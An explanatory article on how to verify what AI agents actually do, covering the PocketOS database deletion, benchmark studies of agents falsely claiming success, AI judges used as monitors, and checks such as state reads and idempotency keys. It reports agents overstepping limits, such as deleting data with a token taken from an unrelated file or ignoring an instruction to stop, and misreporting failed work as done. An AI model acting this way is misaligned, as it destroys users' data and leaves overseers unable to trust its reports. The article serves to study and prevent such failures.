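# Verifying what AI systems do, compared with checking what they say

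## What is the difference between a wrong answer and a wrong action?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools, accounts or machinery, as well as producing text. Chatbots mainly answer questions, and a reader can check an answer against a reference book or a second source before acting on it. Agents book flights, send payments, edit company records and steer cars, so checking whether they worked properly involves more than checking whether what they wrote was true.

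There is no single agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a practical definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it do things such as run code, call outside software or send messages. An action is a step the system takes that changes something outside itself, such as a record, a bank balance or a vehicle's position. The effect is what the action changed, which may differ from what someone requested and from what the agent later reports.

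### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle records for car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which held live customer data. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a practice copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

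On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's account agrees on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's Abdelwahab wrote that the request carried a valid token, so the API (the interface through which programs send Railway instructions) carried it out as it would for any script. The two accounts differ on the token, which Crane had created to manage web domains. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers; Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick. By both accounts, this token could do far more than its job required.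 Railway had kept separate disaster copies offsite, and the data was recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive as saying that his team restored it 30 minutes after he and Crane connected.

When Crane asked for its reasons, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that deleting the volume would affect only staging. A fact-checker would have found most of that explanation accurate, but this would not have restored the deleted volume.

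The agent's guess was a false factual claim. Checking Railway's documentation, or which environments shared the volume, might have exposed it, but in Crane's account the guess came to light only after the data was gone. A chatbot that made the same mistake would have displayed it on a screen for an engineer to read. Correcting the guess would not have been enough, because even if the volume had belonged to staging alone, the agent would still have taken a token nobody had given it for that purpose and deleted something nobody had asked it to delete.

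The PocketOS deletion turned out to be reversible, but a careful fact-checker would probably also have accepted the agent's statement that it was irreversible, because that was Railway's official position. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum about a deletion eleven days earlier, a Railway employee told another customer that deleting a volume through the API was immediate and permanent.

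### What has to be established about an action

Whether an action is right depends on the circumstances, whereas an answer such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is correct no matter who asks or when. A refund is proper if the customer is owed one, the person who ordered it had the authority, and the amount is within the current limit. The same refund can be improper an hour later if any of these conditions has changed.

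In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe what has to happen for a request to an agent to produce a safe result. The agent has to interpret the request correctly, and the person making it needs the authority to do so. Conditions at that moment have to permit each action, and the surrounding system has to carry it out in the way the agent assumed. Somebody has to observe the final state and the important side effects, and a failure has to trigger containment or repair. Zhu and Cai add that a fluent explanation from the agent doesn't verify that any of these conditions were met.

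In the PocketOS case, only some links in that chain failed. PocketOS had every right to delete its own volumes, so the authority of the person in charge was not the problem. But a routine task in staging was not an order to delete anything, and the agent guessed wrongly that the storage system would confine the deletion to staging. The most damaging side effect, the loss of access to the backups, came from how Railway had arranged its storage.

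Checking actions one at a time can also miss problems because, as Zhu and Cai point out, a sequence of individually permitted calls may add up to an outcome that nobody would have permitted. For example, a system could issue fifty refunds to the same account, each just under the limit. Instructions in ordinary language also rarely settle how far permission extends. "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit and leaves open whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable.

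For this reason they treat an agent as a combination of four parts: the model, the software around it that supplies tools and credentials (the "harness"), the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates the task. At PocketOS those were Claude, Cursor, Railway's systems and Crane's company. The rental firms and the people at their counters were outside all four and delegated nothing, but they bore much of the effect.

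In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) include those outsiders in their diagnostic, which traces a single action through seven stages, with a question at each. The table shortens the questions and gives whatever answers the published accounts of the PocketOS deletion provide.

| Stage | Question | The PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who delegated the action, over which resources and people, and until when? | Nobody asked for a deletion. The token supplied the access, and Crane had made it for managing web domains. |
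| Action | Which step carried the consequence, and what did it touch? | One delete request, on a volume that held live data. |
| Trace | What evidence ties the request, the rules, the step and the change together, and who can see it? | The command survives. The published reason for it comes from text the agent produced afterwards. |
| Checkpoint | What pauses the work before the change, and who can refuse? | Nothing in the API. Railway's own dashboard held the same deletion for 48 hours. |
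| Validation | What checks the action, on what evidence, how independently of the agent, and can it stop the action? | Railway's system checked that the token was valid. By its own later text, the agent did not check what the volume was for. |
| Recovery | What can someone undo or repair, who can do it, and how soon? | Railway could, from offsite copies. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know that. |
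| Contestation | Who may challenge the action, by what route, and with what remedy? | Crane complained publicly on X. Neither company's account mentions a route for the rental firms' customers. |

The authors do not want every small action to trigger seven prompts, and a step that only reads data may need almost none of this. They object that public descriptions of agents cover some controls far better than others. They went through 63 papers, manuals and policy documents to see which controls a reader could identify. How the agent used its tools was clear in 40 of them, and its activity records in 37. A pause before the consequential step was clear in 6, an independent check in 4, a way to repair the effect in 2, and a way for someone to challenge it in 1. One person did the main classification, the sample favoured documents rich in technical detail, and a company may have controls it does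 not publish. The counts therefore measure what outsiders can see, which still matters because outsiders cannot rely on a control they cannot see.

### Can anyone undo it?

Actions differ from answers largely in how far they can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's situation into the information it has accumulated and the state of the world. A developer can always roll back the information by cutting the text short, but can roll back the world only in part, depending on what the agent did to it.

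Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a full undo: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or program responsible can already restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. By that standard, the PocketOS deletion was never fully reversible, even though the data was restored. Railway's offsite copies met the first condition. The second was not met because Crane could not use those copies without Railway, and the third was not met because customers at rental counters had already encountered the changed state that Saturday.

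The paper sorts actions into five classes on this basis. R0 covers steps that only read. R1 covers changes that can be restored exactly, and R2 covers changes that can be reversed apart from a small, agreed difference. R3 is the default for destructive operations inside a closed system. R4 covers any action the classifier does not recognise, as well as sending content to outsiders, since people who have read a message still know what it said after the sender deletes it.

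Restoring the state from before an agent acted can itself do damage. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, sometimes let another writer change it afterwards, and compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text but erased the other writer's work in both scenarios that had a second writer. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. Similarly, removing a database table that the agent had added could erase a row that someone else had since put in it. The database would then look exactly as it had before the agent started, so comparing the two states would not reveal the loss.

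Anthropic looked at 998,481 tool calls (single uses of an outside tool) by its customers' agents and classed 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use, and put 115 of the 203 that change anything, or 57%, in R4. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic counted uses, nearly half of them in software engineering, where file edits are easy to reverse, while Waghmare and Sufi counted tools, whether or not anyone uses them. Both figures rest on uncertain judgments. Claude did the classifying for Anthropic, and when one of the tool study's own authors later reviewed 148 of the original ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched. Most of the disagreements moved a tool towards the irreversible end.

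Builders have also worked least on repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it found, and the rollback of outside effects such as payments and deletions rarer still. The PocketOS case suggests that some of this gap is easy to close. A week after the deletion, Railway (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as its dashboard already allowed. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that where no such window is possible, checking has to come earlier, and that the harder an effect is to repair, the more evidence and independent review should be required beforehand. Speed is another reason to check first. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds, which leaves little time for a person to notice and intervene.

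### Where the contrast is weaker than it looks

Wrong answers also do harm when people act on them. A nurse who reads a wrong dose off a screen and gives it has turned a wrong answer into a wrong action. The nurse's judgment can protect the patient, but only as well as the nurse checks the dose. Shi and DiFranzo cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that people may accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. Text can also be an action. An author can fix a false statement in a private draft, but the same statement has already had an effect once it is emailed to a thousand customers. The important distinction in practice is whether someone can still stop the output before it has an effect.

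Many actions are easier to check than answers because the result is recorded in a database. Zhu and Cai list kinds of evidence that do not depend on the agent's own account: database fields, line-by-line records of code changes, test results and receipts. They describe τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers and are scored on whether the final database state satisfies the task's rules, so nobody has to judge how persuasive the conversation was. When an agent is told to make a document accurate or treat a person fairly, no single field holds the result, and people have to do some of the judging.

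Checks of this kind can miss mistakes, however. At PocketOS, a test of whether the volume was gone would have passed, because the deletion worked. To catch the mistake, the test would have had to cover the backups and whether anyone wanted the volume deleted. A success message is also no substitute for checking the database. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, an August 2026 post on Railway's forum, meirelon reported that the same delete request returned "true" but left the volume in place. Agents, like ordinary software, can report completing an action that never happened.

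### Long tasks and clean records

Agents usually take many steps, and small error rates add up. Suppose a task needs twenty steps, each has a 99% chance of being right, and an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, about 18 in every 100 twenty-step runs contain at least one mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) extends the calculation and finds that the chance of a flawless run drops below half at 69 steps. The same arithmetic applies to repeated tasks, so an agent that handles a booking correctly 99% of the time has an 82% chance of completing twenty bookings without a mistake.

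The assumption that errors are independent matters a lot here, and real agents depart from it in both directions. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on chains of linked software tasks. The model gpt-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when tested on them individually, which predicts success on about 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it succeeded on 72.7%. The gap probably reflects some real competence and probably also the grading, which checks the last segment and the earlier results that later ones depend on, so a harmless slip in the middle can go uncounted. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found the opposite: reliability fell faster over long tasks than independent errors would predict. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) offers a reason, reporting that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

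Errors also come in clusters. In software work, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a right one. In computer use, where the agent works through a screen, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the decline over long tasks to this sort of correlation, but clustering alone makes flawless runs more common, because the same number of mistakes falls in fewer runs. If the software percentages held at every step, just under 5% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. Independent errors at that rate would leave 37% of twenty-step runs without a mistake, while clustered errors would leave a little over half. The decline is more likely due to accuracy steadily worsening as a task goes on.

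For actions, it matters whether the percentage measures final success or the chance that every step was right. If an agent drafts a wrong paragraph, then notices and rewrites it, the final answer is still good. But if it pays the wrong supplier, then notices and pays the right one, it has finished its task and the money from the first payment is still missing. The rate of final success is a fair measure when people can undo every step. Otherwise, the chance that every step was right is the safer measure, and 82% is a poor figure for a business that runs the task every day.

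The second calculation concerns how much a spotless record proves. Suppose an agent has gone through n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean run very unlikely, so it is possible to ask how high p could be before the record became a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. That leaves np ≈ 3, or

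p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 flawless trials, the failure rate could still be nearly 3%. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes about 300 trials without a failure, and supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the 300 trials tested one kind of step and a task requires twenty such steps in a row, the evidence supports only about 82% reliability for the whole task (0.99^20), and only if the errors are independent.

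The rule assumes that the trials resemble the work to come, which is hard to arrange when some actions are rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. At that rate, a random sample of 300 calls would contain two or three irreversible ones, so a clean record would provide almost no evidence about the calls that matter most. Collecting 300 irreversible calls at random would take about 37,500 calls. It is more effective to look for them deliberately, along with the circumstances that provoke them, such as a credential that does not work. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. If the agent reported success and nobody checked the database, the trial increases n without testing anything.

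## How can anyone tell whether an agent did what it says it did?

A customer asks an airline's agent to change a booking and return part of the fare. The agent replies that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database shows no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses a case like this to introduce false success, where an agent reports that a task is done but the system it was working on shows otherwise. A crash or refusal would have prompted the customer to try again, but after a false success, the customer may not check until the card statement arrives.

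A state check would have found the problem. It reads the database, account or device after an action to see whether the action had the intended effect. For the refund, a short program could look up the booking and check that there is exactly one refund, for $686, to the right card. The program does not need the agent's message, but someone has to decide beforehand what the database should contain.

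### How often agents report work they have not done

Advani collected 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, which succeeded the τ-bench customer-service test and also scores agents on the final state of the database. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and failed in 1,730 runs. Advani used the wording of the last message to sort these failures into claims of success, such as "successfully", and admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". About a fifth fitted both descriptions or neither, so Advani left them unclassified. A manual review of 200 sorted messages agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases.

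| Type of customer service | Runs | Failed runs | Failed runs that the agent reported as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

The last column gives shares of the failures, so it overstates how often a customer would receive a false report. In the airline runs, 45% of 393 failures is about 177 false reports of success, or about one run in ten. The agents completed the other 1,404 airline tasks correctly. If they reported success on all of those, about 177 of 1,581 success reports were false, or about one in nine.

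GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, even though Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Advani examined that thinking and found that the model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks could check the state independently. A customer who can test a phone is more likely to catch an agent's false claim that it works. But Advani calls this an observation, not a proven cause, because tau2-bench has only one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways.

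Sorting messages by their wording could distort the results, so Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate personal apps for email, shopping and payments. The agent ends each run by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, which leaves no wording to interpret. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8% said "success". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2023 and 2024, so the figure describes older agents. It also excludes two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished.

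Newer models still claim to have finished tasks they failed. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had two current agents operate simulated robot arms on 30 tasks, such as setting up a row of dominoes or folding a T-shirt. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, declared the task complete in 82.1% of the runs it failed, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%. Of all the agents' completion claims, 26.0% of Claude Code's and 21.8% of Codex's were false. That is roughly twice the rate in the airline runs, though moving objects with a robot arm is a very different job from editing a booking.

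A coding agent can report each step accurately and still be wrong that it finished the task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to a new branch (a separate line of development) in the main project. The request it was supposed to update drew on a different branch in a contributor's copy, so anyone who opened the request would have found the work missing.

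Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they had done. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. The sample is small, but it suggests that anyone with limited time to check can accept admissions of failure and concentrate on claims of success.

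AI developers have also started to measure false claims of completion. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores them in the safety reports it publishes with its models, and OpenAI lists overclaimed success among the misbehaviours it found in coding work.

### Can a second AI system catch the false reports?

Writing a state check for every task takes work, so many developers use a second model to read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on a sample of the tau2-bench runs. Each judge scored every run on how likely it was to be a false success.

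The usual measure for scores of this kind is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. No judge in Advani's test exceeded 0.65, whatever instructions it received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which the agent had not seen.

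The judges did badly mainly because they treated confident language as evidence. Advani also measured how well their scores separated false successes from honest failures, and the AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, far worse than guessing. The judges saw a failure when an agent wrote "I'm unable to do that", but saw a success when an agent that had failed just as completely wrote "your refund has been processed".

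Advani got better results with a much cruder tool, simple text classifiers that count words and pairs of words and learn from labelled examples which of them go with false success. On tasks absent from the training examples, the classifiers scored about 0.83 and took about a millisecond per run. Like the judges, they do not check the database. They learn how failed runs tend to be worded in one line of business, and their scores dropped below 0.70 when Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse. They are useful for choosing which runs a person should look at, but they cannot establish whether a particular customer got a refund.

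Advani's most striking comparison needs a correction. If a company reviewed only the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious, the paper reports, the classifier would catch 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. However, the paper also gives the share of flagged runs that really were false successes, 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, and from these figures it is possible to work out how common false successes were in each test:

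classifier: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 ≈ 7% of runs

judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 ≈ 45% of runs

Nearly half the runs in the judge's sample were therefore false successes. Flagging a tenth of the runs could catch at most about 22% of those, even if every flag were right. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the share of false successes. The classifier still does better on it, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64, but by less than the 72% and 13% suggest.

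Bai and colleagues got a far better result from an AI judge. They gave GPT-6 Astra only the robot task and the last camera images the agent received before declaring the task complete. The judge caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, while confirming more than 95% of each agent's true ones. The test was favourable because it covered only 23 of the 30 tasks. They left out six where a still image does not clearly show the outcome, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent completed.

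The type of evidence does not seem to explain the whole difference. A picture of a fallen domino shows the state of the world, whereas a transcript mostly shows what the agent did and said, but Codex already had the pictures. In one run it noted that a domino had fallen while it was handling the pieces, and it declared the task complete anyway. The same underlying model recognised the failure when it saw the images in a new conversation, so judging without the preceding work in view evidently helped. Codex had also made 92.1% of its false claims without taking another look at the scene, and Claude Code 69.7%. GPT-6 Astra is also much newer than any of Advani's judges, which may account for some of the difference.

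Transcripts are sometimes good evidence. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 look for broken rules in τ-bench transcripts, given the company policy and the correct solution. They reviewed 131 runs it had flagged and agreed with it on 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the agent. The transcript contains most of what the judge needs for this task, because it can tell whether an agent misquoted a refund rule by comparing the transcript with the policy. They reviewed only flagged runs, so the results don't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

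*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) comes closest to testing the evidence directly. The researchers gave agents running seven models two jobs on a live storage service spread over several sites. The agents had 30 seconds either to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it arrived, or to delete a file everywhere. A separate program checked the storage every three seconds until the deadline, and its results served as the reference. The researchers then asked what someone with less evidence would have concluded about the same runs. Each job was run 56 times, and the file arrived on time in 33 of the copying runs.

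| Basis for accepting the task as done | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Real copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No errors from the calls or the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| An AI judge reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the storage when the agent reported | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, made the opposite mistake from Advani's judges. It never accepted a failed job, but it withheld approval from 20 of the 33 real copies and all 40 real deletions. In the deletion runs, this was usually because it could not reach a verdict. A judge without the decisive evidence may lean towards approving or withholding approval, and either way it will get many cases wrong. For copying, a single check of the storage nearly eliminated the errors. The kind of evidence therefore matters a good deal,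 but it cannot explain the whole contrast between Advani's judges and the robot judge.

A lack of error messages was poor evidence that a copy had arrived on time. When the researchers slowed the connection enough to make every copy late, the calls still succeeded and the service's status still showed as healthy. A monitor relying on those signals would have accepted 47 of the 56 late copies.

In 20 of the 21 false reports about copying, the agent had tried at least once to read something back before reporting. In six cases it saw nothing at the target and still reported success. In five it assumed the file had arrived because the transfer job was submitted successfully, and in four it mistook the folder's total size for the file's. In another five, the copy arrived after the deadline.

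In a separate comparison, telling the agents exactly what the check would look for cut failures from 23 of 56 runs to 8. The agents still reported six of those eight failed runs as complete. Clear instructions reduced the number of false reports by reducing failures, but did little to make the agents report the remaining failures honestly.

Orzechowski and colleagues then accepted an agent's "done" only after the checking program had detected the required state. If the agent had acted on the wrong target, the system sent it back with the right one, and if the service was slow, the system waited. Of 112 copying runs, 109 ended in an accepted completion, and later observations contradicted none of them. The other three ended with an explicit statement that the result was unverified. For the two models with separate billing, the arrangement added between 5% and 17% to the cost of running the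 model. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of agents' running reports on their own progress, similarly concludes that such reports help with diagnosis but are unsafe as the sole authority when trusted records can show the state.

### When the state check is wrong

A single check of the storage missed 9 of the 16 failed deletions, which shows that checking the real state is not enough if the check comes at the wrong moment. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. In this benchmark, agents repair business software while simulated users keep working. In one modified task, a process the agent could not reach broke the database again about once a second, so no repair could last. One agent was run on this task 17 times and reported the fault resolved in 11 of them. In each of those 11 runs, it had first tried writing to the database, and the write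 had succeeded because the fault had not yet returned.

The agent had tested the real system, as careful engineers recommend, and reported a result that was correct at that moment. But all 11 runs failed the benchmark's own checks, which measure how the service performs under continuing traffic after the agent has finished. On the normal version of the task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs, so its brief test was adequate for an ordinary fault but misleading for a recurring one.

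Agents often stopped too early in the main benchmark too. They carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 runs, but 340 of those failed only because the service had not recovered when it was graded. Sometimes a queue of old requests was still draining. More often the fault had left damage that the repair did not fix, such as duplicated records. In 782 failed runs, the change was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. A useful check on a repair therefore has to specify how long the effect must last and what it must survive.

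Other checks measure the wrong thing. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), Song, Zhang and colleagues audited the programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task, for 142 tasks from three benchmarks. They used an AI system to compare each instruction with the code of its check, build situations where the two might conflict, and run the original check on them. A second model then examined pictures of the scene. They found 61 defects in 49 tasks. In 40 cases the check passed incomplete work, and in 21 it rejected work that satisfied the instruction.

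In one task, the robot was supposed to shake a bottle, but the check passed once the robot had lifted it 3 cm. In another, the robot was supposed to place an object on a stand. The check passed while the robot was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand, because it was based on the command sent to the gripper ("open") and not on whether the fingers had let go. This is the same mistake as treating an accepted transfer job as a delivered file. Other checks wrongly failed robots because they included requirements that weren't in the instruction. One robot picked up two bottles as told but failed because the check also required the bottles to be in the middle of the table.

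Song and colleagues repaired the checks by reading the physical state, matching the conditions to the instruction, and requiring success to last for one second, so that a toppling stack of blocks would not count. They then scored the same robot runs with the original and repaired checks. The verdicts differed in up to 9.1% of a robot controller's runs, enough to change the ranking of two closely matched systems.

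It is easy to make the same errors when checking a refund. If the correct refund is $686, a check that only looks for a refund entry would accept one of $6.86, and a check that looks for an entry of exactly $686 would reject a correct refund paid in two parts. Checking each step separately does not solve this, because a robot can pick up and put down every piece properly and still build the wrong thing. When Bai and colleagues added automatic checks on every grasp and placement, the share of failed runs that ended with a claim of completion fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%, and the success rate stayed the same.

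A state check can also be right about the result and miss how the agent got there. Cao and colleagues looked for breaches of procedure in τ-bench runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. They found at least one breach in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and in 78% of Mistral-Large-3's successes on airline tasks, with Kimi-K2-Thinking in between. If such runs did not count as successes, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks would fall from 79% to 58%.

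These percentages cover a wide range of faults. Some agents took actions that the company's rules prohibited. Others told the customer about rules that did not exist, invented prices or confirmation numbers, or ignored a stated preference, and one such lapse was enough to disqualify a run. Prohibited actions made up 35.1% of the violations in GPT-5's airline runs and 24.2% in Mistral's. The headline figure treats a wrong explanation of the refund policy, given with the right refund, the same as a skipped required check, although the first is less serious. Neither fault would show in the final database, so finding them requires a record of the agent's steps and a copy of the rules.

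The benchmark also had faults. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that approved an action, so the agent had no chance to carry it out. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident. In other tasks, the expected solution left out a legitimate alternative, so an agent that helped the customer in an acceptable way could lose credit for changing the database.

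### A payment request that times out

Sometimes the agent itself doesn't have enough information to determine what happened. Suppose it sends a bank a request to pay a supplier €400, gets no reply for ten seconds, and its software then reports a timeout. The agent gets the same error message whether the request was lost on the way to the bank, the bank refused it, the bank is still processing it, or the bank paid the supplier and only the confirmation was lost.

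*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes this as a gap between the response channel, through which the agent hears back, and the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. If the agent gets no response and assumes the payment failed, it will send the request again, and the supplier will have €800 if the first payment went through. If it assumes the payment succeeded, the supplier may be left with nothing.

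Their remedy is to look before trying again. After a timeout, a program reads the state without changing it and returns one of three answers:

- **True:** the account shows a payment of €400 to this supplier for this invoice. The agent reports that the payment is done and sends nothing more.
- **False:** the account is up to date and shows no such payment. The agent can send the request again.
- **Unknown:** the bank's records are unavailable, or the payment is still pending. The agent waits and looks again, up to a fixed limit.

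The third answer, "I can't see", matters most here, because a program limited to yes and no has to report it as one or the other. Reporting "no" leads to double payments, and reporting "yes" leads to missed ones. In the published procedure, an agent that reaches the limit without an answer reports failure. That is risky for payments, because a person who reads "failed" may well pay the supplier by hand. The system built by Orzechowski and colleagues has a separate verdict for missing evidence, NotDetermined, which describes this situation more accurately.

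An agent that checks whether a payment went through before retrying can still pay twice. Large systems keep several copies of their records, and a copy can lag behind. The program might read an old copy, find no payment and return "false" a moment before the payment appears. The agent would then send the payment again.

An idempotency key closes this gap. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The key is a unique label that the agent attaches to the payment request and reuses whenever it repeats that request. The bank stores each key with the outcome. If a request arrives with a key the bank has already processed, the bank returns the earlier outcome and moves no money. This works even when the agent is wrong about what happened, but only if the bank supports such keys.

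The label has to stay the same for every retry of one payment and differ between separate payments. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. A retry that falls into the next block gets a new label, so the bank would pay again. Two genuine payments with identical contents in the same block get the same label, so the bank would drop the second. Creating a random label when someone first orders the payment, and saving it until the payment is settled, avoids both problems.

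The researchers tested the approach in 300 simulated runs with a small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts, delayed updates, half-finished actions and conflicts at three frequencies. At the highest, 35% of calls timed out after the agent had sent them. The ordinary agent retried after an error without checking whether the call had worked, while the second agent checked first and used keys.

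| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicated actions: retrying blindly | Runs with duplicated actions: checking first | Task success: retrying blindly | Task success: checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
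| Record invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Record invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 25 runs, so 20% means five runs. On both tasks, the drop in duplicates at the highest fault level is too large to be chance, but several of the smaller differences could be. An agent can also have a high success rate and still create many duplicates. On the invoice task at the highest fault level, the agent that retried blindly succeeded in 96% of its runs and duplicated something in 76%.

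The improved agent's perfect score on the customer task deserves some suspicion. The agent succeeded in every run at the highest fault level but repeated an action in a fifth of them, so the success test cannot have counted every repeated action as a failure. The published success condition checks whether the customer's account is active and has an activation time, but not how many welcome messages were sent. The keys also did not stop every repeat, although they should have if each retry had carried the same key and the receiving system had always honoured it.

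To find out which part of the method helped, the researchers reran the customer task at the medium fault level with three versions of the agent. These runs used a different configuration, so their rates can be compared only with one another. Blind retrying succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. Checking first and retrying only if necessary succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. Checking and never retrying did at least as well, with 80% success and 20% duplicates. A retry can repair a real failure, but it is also another action that can go wrong. If an agent checks a payment, finds no clear answer and stops, a supplier may wait a day for €400. That delay is usually easier to put right than recovering a second €400 sent by mistake.

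## What can stop a wrong action before it takes effect?

A state check finds a wrong payment after the money has left the account. Other checks run before the action and can stop the payment. They range from permissions, which need almost no judgement once set, to approval, where a person accepts or rejects a proposed action.

An instruction to be careful is much weaker than any of these. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Giving the agent the relevant facts isn't reliable either. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that work through a screen. In every run of a DeepSeek model where the page with the decisive fact was on the agent's path, that page loaded before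 the decision. The agent still confirmed the harmful action in between 39% and 87% of those runs, depending on the set-up.

### Narrow permissions and spending limits

A grant is a recorded permission, issued by a system other than the agent, that specifies what the agent may do. If the PocketOS token had covered only web domains, Railway would have refused the request to delete the volume without anyone needing to judge the agent's reasons.

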